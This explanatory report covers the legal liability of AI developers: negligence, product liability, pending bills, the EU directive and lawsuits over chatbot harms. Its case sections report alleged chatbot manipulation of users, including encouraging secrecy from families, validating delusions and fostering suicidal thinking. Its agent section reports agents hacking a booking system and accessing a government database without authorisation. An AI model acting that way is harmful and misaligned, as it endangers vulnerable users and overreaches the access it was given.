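Someone suing for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The hypothetical chatbot company, whose tests showed that its product encouraged unhappy users to hide their troubles from their families, can illustrate all four.

A company generally owes a duty of care to people whom its conduct exposes to a foreseeable risk of physical harm. According to Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), courts have found that releasing an AI system can create such a duty. They have looked at how companies designed and controlled their systems, not whether the AI itself did wrong. The chatbot company would struggle to deny that it owed its young users a duty.

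The company breached that duty if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Breach may be the hardest part to prove against most AI developers, because the industry has few settled safety practices to compare them with. Here the company knew of a specific danger and did nothing, so the family's case is unusually strong.

To establish causation, the family must show that the girl would probably have been safe if the company had taken reasonable precautions. The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the company's conduct careless. If she had stopped confiding in anyone before she found the chatbot, the company could argue that the chatbot made no difference.

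Finally, the girl must have suffered damage. Negligence law compensates people for harm that has already happened, usually physical injury or damage to property. A company that takes a terrible risk but causes no harm owes nothing, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Negligence law is therefore much better suited to everyday harms than to the worst dangers that AI executives describe.

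Judge Hand later turned the idea behind *The T.J. Hooper* into a formula for deciding whether a company was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, he wrote that a company is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The table applies the formula to invented figures for a chatbot, valuing each injury at $5 million.

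| Safeguard | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Loss prevented per year | Would a reasonable firm adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection of users in distress | $5 million | 10 | $50 million | Yes |
| Human review, added to automatic detection | $20 million | 2 more | $10 million | No |

Detection is worth buying. Even if the firm gave it only a one-in-five chance of working, the expected saving would be $10 million, twice the cost. The burden also includes inconvenience to users. If false alarms cost innocent users the equivalent of $30 million, the total burden would be $35 million, still less than $50 million.

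Human review costs more than the harm it prevents. Detection and human review together cost $25 million and prevent $60 million in losses, but nearly all of that benefit comes from detection, so the combined figures don't justify adding human review. Nor can a developer use the combined cost as a reason not to install detection.

The formula also shows why liability may do too little to prevent catastrophes. Suppose another $5 million safeguard would remove a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. At $5 million per death, the expected loss is again $50 million a year, so the developer should buy the safeguard. But a company with $20 billion in assets can't pay $500 billion in damages. Its expected payout is 1/10,000 of $20 billion, or $2 million a year, so a company that cared only about lawsuits would not buy the $5 million safeguard.

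Courts rarely calculate whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Juries usually have to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody can measure the probability of harm for many AI risks. Still, none of the three quantities depends on whether a regulator has required the precaution.

### Defective products and deceptive claims

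Product liability gives injured people further claims. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow although it does not bind them. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The family could argue that the chatbot company should have checked ages or stopped the chatbot from encouraging secrecy. A product is also defective if it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk.

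Both tests resemble negligence, although courts in some states ask instead whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the Restatement, liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design. It is unclear what would count as a manufacturing defect in a model that can answer the same question differently each time.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices under federal consumer-protection law, and every state has a similar law. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests show otherwise may break these laws before anyone is hurt. After the Hugging Face incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described this as a sign that the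 attorneys general might investigate under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

### What obeying a regulation proves

Under section 4 of the Restatement, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective as to the risks the regulation addresses. But complying with every regulation usually doesn't prevent a court from finding a product defective, because regulations set a minimum and a manufacturer may know of dangers that the regulator never considered. A jury may still treat compliance as evidence of safety, and some states, including Texas, presume that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal standard.

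If obeying a rule does not excuse a manufacturer, the absence of a rule can hardly do so. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a closely related argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). A boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell into the water, and her husband sued the motor's manufacturer, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The manufacturer argued that the lawsuit was blocked because the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. A federal decision not to regulate can sometimes override state law, but only if the government meant to leave companies free to choose. Congress's failure to agree on an AI bill is much weaker evidence of that intention than the Coast Guard's decision was.

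The absence of rules does help developers in one way. When a company violates a safety statute, courts often treat the violation as proof of carelessness. Without a statute, the plaintiff has to prove what reasonable care required, usually with expensive expert witnesses.

### How a developer's warnings affect its liability

A specific warning can satisfy the duty to warn. If a company prominently tells adult users that its chatbot invents facts, someone who relies on an invented fact without checking has a weaker claim. Petrin found that courts have declined to hold developers strictly liable merely for releasing systems known to make mistakes, and have considered developers' warnings and efforts to reduce errors. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one such case, a defamation suit.

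General warnings are much less useful to a defendant. A public statement that AI might cause extinction does not warn parents that long conversations can isolate their daughter. A warning to customers also doesn't protect outsiders. Cardozo discussed a nineteenth-century case in which a manufacturer had pointed out a flaw in a saw's balance wheel to a buyer who wanted something cheap. The court did not hold the manufacturer liable to a later user, and Cardozo explained that the wheel had lasted five years, so the danger could hardly have been imminent. Since *MacPherson*, a buyer's willingness to take a risk has been a weak defense against a claim by an injured third party.

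Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that could reasonably have removed a danger usually can't avoid liability just by warning about it, because people miss warnings, forget them or can't act on them.

A developer's published risk report may help a plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. A report describing the same kind of failure that injured the plaintiff would be strong evidence, but an essay about superintelligence would prove little in a case about a wrong drug dose. Evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also support punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

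Staying silent to avoid this gives a company only limited protection. Plaintiffs can demand internal test results before trial, and under the *Borel* standard, a court can hold a manufacturer to what an expert would have known. The rules of evidence also protect companies that fix their products, because plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove earlier carelessness.

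### Voluntary standards and terms of service

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. No general law requires developers to follow it, but a plaintiff's expert can point to a recommended step that a developer skipped. A developer that followed the framework and kept records has evidence in its favour. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records can greatly reduce a company's liability.

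"Legal force" slightly overstates the framework's effect, since a jury may disregard a voluntary standard, and the framework mostly describes how to manage risk without specifying how safe a model must be. A developer's own safety policy can also become evidence if the company breaks it. Courts are often reluctant to treat such a policy as the legal standard, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves stricter rules than the law requires.

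Terms of service protect developers less than users may think. American courts usually enforce clauses between businesses that limit compensation for financial loss. They are much less willing to enforce them against a consumer with a physical injury, and the Restatement rejects such disclaimers for new products. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and bystanders never agreed to the terms. Clauses requiring private arbitration are more effective. They leave the duty of care unchanged but often rule out class actions, without which small claims can be too expensive to pursue.

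A developer can also use a contract to make another company pay for harm the model causes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The victim can still sue the developer, but the smaller firm may have agreed to reimburse the developer.

### When developers have a stronger defence

Developers can sometimes avoid liability because courts and legislators have not fully adapted older law to AI. Product liability law, for example, developed around physical goods. McCarty (2026) noted in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software provided as a service has typically faced less liability than products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that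 the information in a book was not a product, and a developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are not a product either.

The comparison is weaker when the plaintiff objects to a design feature, such as the lack of an age check. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, but notes that a system may change after release and that many companies may have contributed to it. If a court decides an AI system is not a product, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence.

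Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a company that helped create the information. A search engine that displays a link passes on another person's words, but a chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer seems at least partly responsible for them. The developer can reply that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's request. This argument is plausible when the chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it invents an accusation or encourages a user's suicidal thoughts.

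Section 230 may not apply to complaints about design either. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a deadly car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were not suing Snap as the publisher of anyone's messages.

Developers also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, or protects users' right to receive it. Courts have sometimes refused to hold publishers liable for dangerous information. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against a magazine because its article did not amount to incitement, although a 14-year-old had died imitating the practice it described. A plaintiff can answer that a chatbot responds to one vulnerable person for hours, and that nobody at the company chose its words to express an idea. The First Amendment argument is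 also little help to a developer whose agent breaks into a computer.

A developer may say that the user's own decision caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, with some exceptions, and a criminal's decision to misuse a model can have the same effect. The argument is weakest when the user's act is the danger that made the product unsafe. A company that knows its chatbot encourages suicidal users can't easily call a suicide unforeseeable. In most states, a jury can also reduce the damages to reflect the victim's share of the fault. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to face a rule similar to the one for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if inadequate security made it possible.

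Someone who has only lost money usually can't sue for negligence. If a faulty agent takes a payment system offline for a day, thousands of shops may lose sales, but most could not recover them from the developer. Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no sensible limit. Fraud and some careless misstatements are exceptions. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. The restriction could matter more for AI than it did for cars or asbestos, because agents often work with accounts, data and money.

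### Bills to shield developers or make them easier to sue

A liability shield would give developers the protection that courts have generally refused them. The clearest example is an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444*, a frontier-model developer that met certain conditions would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, rather than through ordinary carelessness. BillTrack50 lists safety protocols and transparency reports among the conditions, and says a developer could satisfy them by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

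OpenAI backed SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Its last listed action was referral to a panel on AI and social media on February 18, 2026. Illinois instead enacted the transparency law whose main duties for large developers begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

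Congress could also pre-empt state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a medical device that federal regulators had approved after a detailed review, because the statute behind that review expressly barred states from adding requirements. AI developers don't have this protection now, though those that want a federal approval system might hope for it. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI statute, a law against sexual images published without consent.

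The pre-emption proposals differ in how much tort law they would remove:

- In March 2026, the White House recommended that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, as Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explained. Depending on its wording, such a law might protect a developer whose careless safeguards had helped a criminal.
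- The three-year ban in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it arguably doesn't target AI, but developers would probably have tested the point in court. Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.
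- A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball avoids that ambiguity. Ball would limit state rules on model development but expressly preserve the common law and consumer-protection law.
- The Trump America AI Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March, would displace some state AI rules but impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. States could still provide greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

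Congress had enacted none of these by early December.

The main bill on the other side is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or unreasonably dangerous defects. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the maker.

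According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would void contract terms that waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the plaintiff could sue the deployer in its place. The bill would displace only conflicting state laws and let states provide stronger protection. It would also apply to new lawsuits over harms that predate it.

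Drug & Device Law (2025), a product liability defence blog, criticised the bill for relying on findings that seemed to come from chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. That objection to the findings is fair, but legislators don't need a verdict to decide that AI software should follow the same rules as other products.

Two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but it has not passed. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both, and they are preparing new legislation on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

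### The European Union's new directive

The EU has settled several of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based software, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

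The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. They cannot claim for pure economic loss.

The directive makes these claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

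- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product violates a mandatory safety requirement that addresses the risk in question.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

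A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. It has a defence if mandatory legal requirements caused the defect, but obeying the rules is not enough. A company that had no rule to obey can't use this defence.

Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The test is what people could have known, so a company can't rely on its own failure to investigate. Member states may restrict this defence. AI developers will probably invoke it often, because nobody can fully explain how large models behave. Courts will then have to decide whether knowing that a model sometimes fails unpredictably counts as having discovered the defect.

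The EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so claims based on carelessness still depend on each country's law.

### Negligence or strict liability for AI agents?

AI agents make it harder to decide who was careless. Axios described an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. If the user never wanted a hack and the developer had taken reasonable precautions, the bumped customer would recover nothing under negligence law.

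Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful, so the absence of regulation would be no defence. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusual activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous however careful people are. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks liability for carelessness can still push companies to improve, as it has in computer security.

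The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems because, it argues, victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more optimistic about proving fault, and told Axios that a court could infer it just from an autonomous vehicle running a red light. That inference works for obvious failures, but less well when an AI agent does something that a careful developer might not have prevented.

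Petrin opposes a general rule of strict liability because the risks of AI depend so much on how it is used, though he accepts that narrower rules may be justified. He thinks cases where nobody was at fault will be rare, since most harm can be traced to a failure in design, testing, warning or supervision.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how widely companies use their agents. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still do $20 million of harm a year while earning it $15 million in profit. Under negligence, it keeps the profit and the victims bear the harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $5 million a year, so it would have to raise prices, restrict the agents to safer tasks or withdraw them. If customers won't pay the higher price, the agents are probably profitable only because outsiders bear the cost. But strict liability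 could discourage agents whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them, as with some medical research.

Intent is also a problem, because many computer-crime laws apply only to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose agent breaks in may not have intended it to. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A week later, Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

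Even under strict liability, courts would have to decide who pays when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third runs it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any responsible company and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This helps victims who can't tell which company made the mistake, but a small firm could have to pay for a large developer's fault if it can't recover the money. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would address that by cancelling contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto others, and would also stop companies from arguing that a model "acted on its own".

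## What has happened when people and states sued AI developers?

People have sued over AI systems under these older rules without waiting for new ones. By October 2026, dozens of private suits were pending against OpenAI alone, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Courts have ruled on who was to blame in very few cases against AI companies, so most of the accusations remain unproven.

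### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. A page elsewhere on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused to refund him, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and alleged negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on).

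Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason customers should check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

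*Moffatt v. Air Canada* has been decided, but the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle what a chatbot's developer would owe, because Air Canada was a deployer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

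Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, with claims including product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices. Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google had rehired both founders a few weeks before the lawsuit, in a deal worth $2.7 billion to Character.AI.

The company argued that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

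Conway let the product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, proceed, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed. According to National Law Review, she allowed the company to invoke its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also kept Google in the case.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle but did not disclose the terms. No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

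### Walters v. OpenAI

Two days before that ruling, OpenAI won a case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the statement was false and that its terms of use warned of errors, according to a legal alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on May 19, 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. She relied partly on OpenAI's warnings and on the failure of the plaintiff, Walters, to show that anyone had believed ChatGPT's claim about him or that it had harmed him. The warning about invented facts helped OpenAI here because the reader was an adult professional who was able to check them and did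 so.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and offered to draft a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, from months to one week to launch before a rival product from Google. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

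OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. It attributed any harm to his misuse of the product. It also cited Section 230 and its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth.

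OpenAI would now find it hard to call conversations like Adam's unforeseeable. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning. It published that figure after Adam's death, so the figure doesn't prove what the company knew at the time. OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. A jury would have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or OpenAI had alerted someone.

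The case has since joined *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group that includes suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. One San Francisco court handles the steps before trial for the whole group, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. OpenAI supported this arrangement and the Raines opposed it, according to the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In early December, the families were still in that court trying to find out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

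### The private suits of 2026

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed five more suits against OpenAI in one week of October, including a proposed class action over children's data.

Another case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026) and the Social Media Victims Law Center, say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

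If the family's account is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a teenager asking about philosophy was misusing ChatGPT. But the family may find it harder than the Raines to show that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, since a conversation about Greek ethics doesn't look like a crisis.

Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. In July, a Florida pastor alleged that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

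Several suits concern crimes by users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, alleges that ChatGPT told him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. Soelberg's estate sued separately, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to stop one of the family's suits, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The bank's case is among those grouped in San Francisco.

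Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later motion covering three suits, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

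The claim that OpenAI could not have known depends on what the gunman wrote and whether the company's monitoring should have caught it. A company clearly cannot claim this once somebody has told it about a particular user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco court ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to hand over the man's chat logs. He was able to order this before any attack, although no AI statute required it.

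### Florida sues OpenAI

On June 1, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that ChatGPT was a dangerous product that had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. He also wanted to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

Uthmeier brought ten counts under Florida law. He wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. One count accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal privacy rules require.

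OpenAI used that count to move the case to federal court in July, arguing that it depended on federal law. Florida called the move "preposterous" and asked for the case to be returned to state court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The judge, Aileen Cannon, had not ruled by late August. In October, Bernard and Hendrix counted Florida's suit among those in state courts, which suggests Florida had won this dispute.

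In September, Uthmeier also asked for an order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

Florida is asking a judge to impose the sort of safeguard that Congress has debated but not enacted. OpenAI could reasonably object that one state court should not set national AI policy. That objection is stronger against controls on all future models than against an order about how ChatGPT treats children in Florida.

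### Meta's settlement as a model

While Florida and OpenAI argued over which court should hear their case, other states made progress in a much larger case over social media. In 2023, forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation accusing Meta of endangering children and designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. In 2026, the judge mostly refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*.

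The trial against Meta began in August with claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the attorneys general represented 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

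Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to:

- pay the states $12 billion, whatever its competitors do;
- restrict teenagers' access at night and their total time on its apps each day;
- offer teenagers a feed that doesn't depend on their personal data, and hide counts of likes by default;
- distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year, with a set level of accuracy;
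- give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and internal documents.

The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, though the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the public probably won't see the audit reports.

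Roughly $5 billion of the total depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Meta must lengthen the nightly block and tighten the daily limit only if they do. This arrangement addresses the competition argument, but Meta still has to make the basic changes immediately.

The settlement doesn't resolve claims by individuals or school districts, and it sets no precedent about what the law requires. New Mexico sued Meta separately and went to trial, where a jury imposed a $375 million penalty. In August, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm.

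These results help explain why states are using consumer-protection law against AI developers. A state can generally win penalties by proving that a company deceived the public, without proving that the product caused each child's injury. AI developers may also get less help from Section 230 than Meta did. But the states' case against Meta took about three years to settle, and the evidence against Meta doesn't show that any AI company did anything wrong.

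### Eight states, then Oregon

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when the company knew it was not.

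They accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and humanlike so that users would trust it and keep talking. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. As evidence that OpenAI only pretended to prioritize safety, they say it largely abandoned its non-profit status and did not keep a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

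The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

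Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17 for $2.035 billion. In the state's announcement, Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused OpenAI of failing to fix the problem even though it "knows that ChatGPT is harming children" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Oregon alleges that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence, exposes children to harmful messages about suicide and eating disorders, and has contributed to deaths. The state filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court and also wants stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

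The state cites several studies of ChatGPT's answers. Such studies can show that the chatbot produces dangerous material, which would be good evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false but much weaker evidence that the material caused a particular death. As of early December, there was no known ruling on the merits in Oregon's suit or in any of the eight filed in October.

### A suit based on the developers' own warnings

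Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings at length and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly, and lists incidents such as an OpenAI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

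The groups want a court order, not damages. They argue that the companies are making their systems more powerful despite knowing they have no reliable way to control them. This legal claim is close to the abdication charge.

The lawsuit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves, and a judge may hesitate to supervise five companies' research. The incidents probably help the plaintiffs more than the predictions of catastrophe do, because a court can decide whether a particular break-in was unlawful without estimating the odds of human extinction.

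### Who pays when a developer cannot?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company owed more than $50 million and planned an auction starting from a $20 million bid by Disney.

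If Disney's $20 million bid were the only money available, creditors would receive less than 40 cents for each dollar owed. Injured people could get even less, because lenders with a claim on specific assets and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first. Injured people might get more if the auction raised more. The company can still sell the rest of the business to someone else, because Disney's bid would buy only a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

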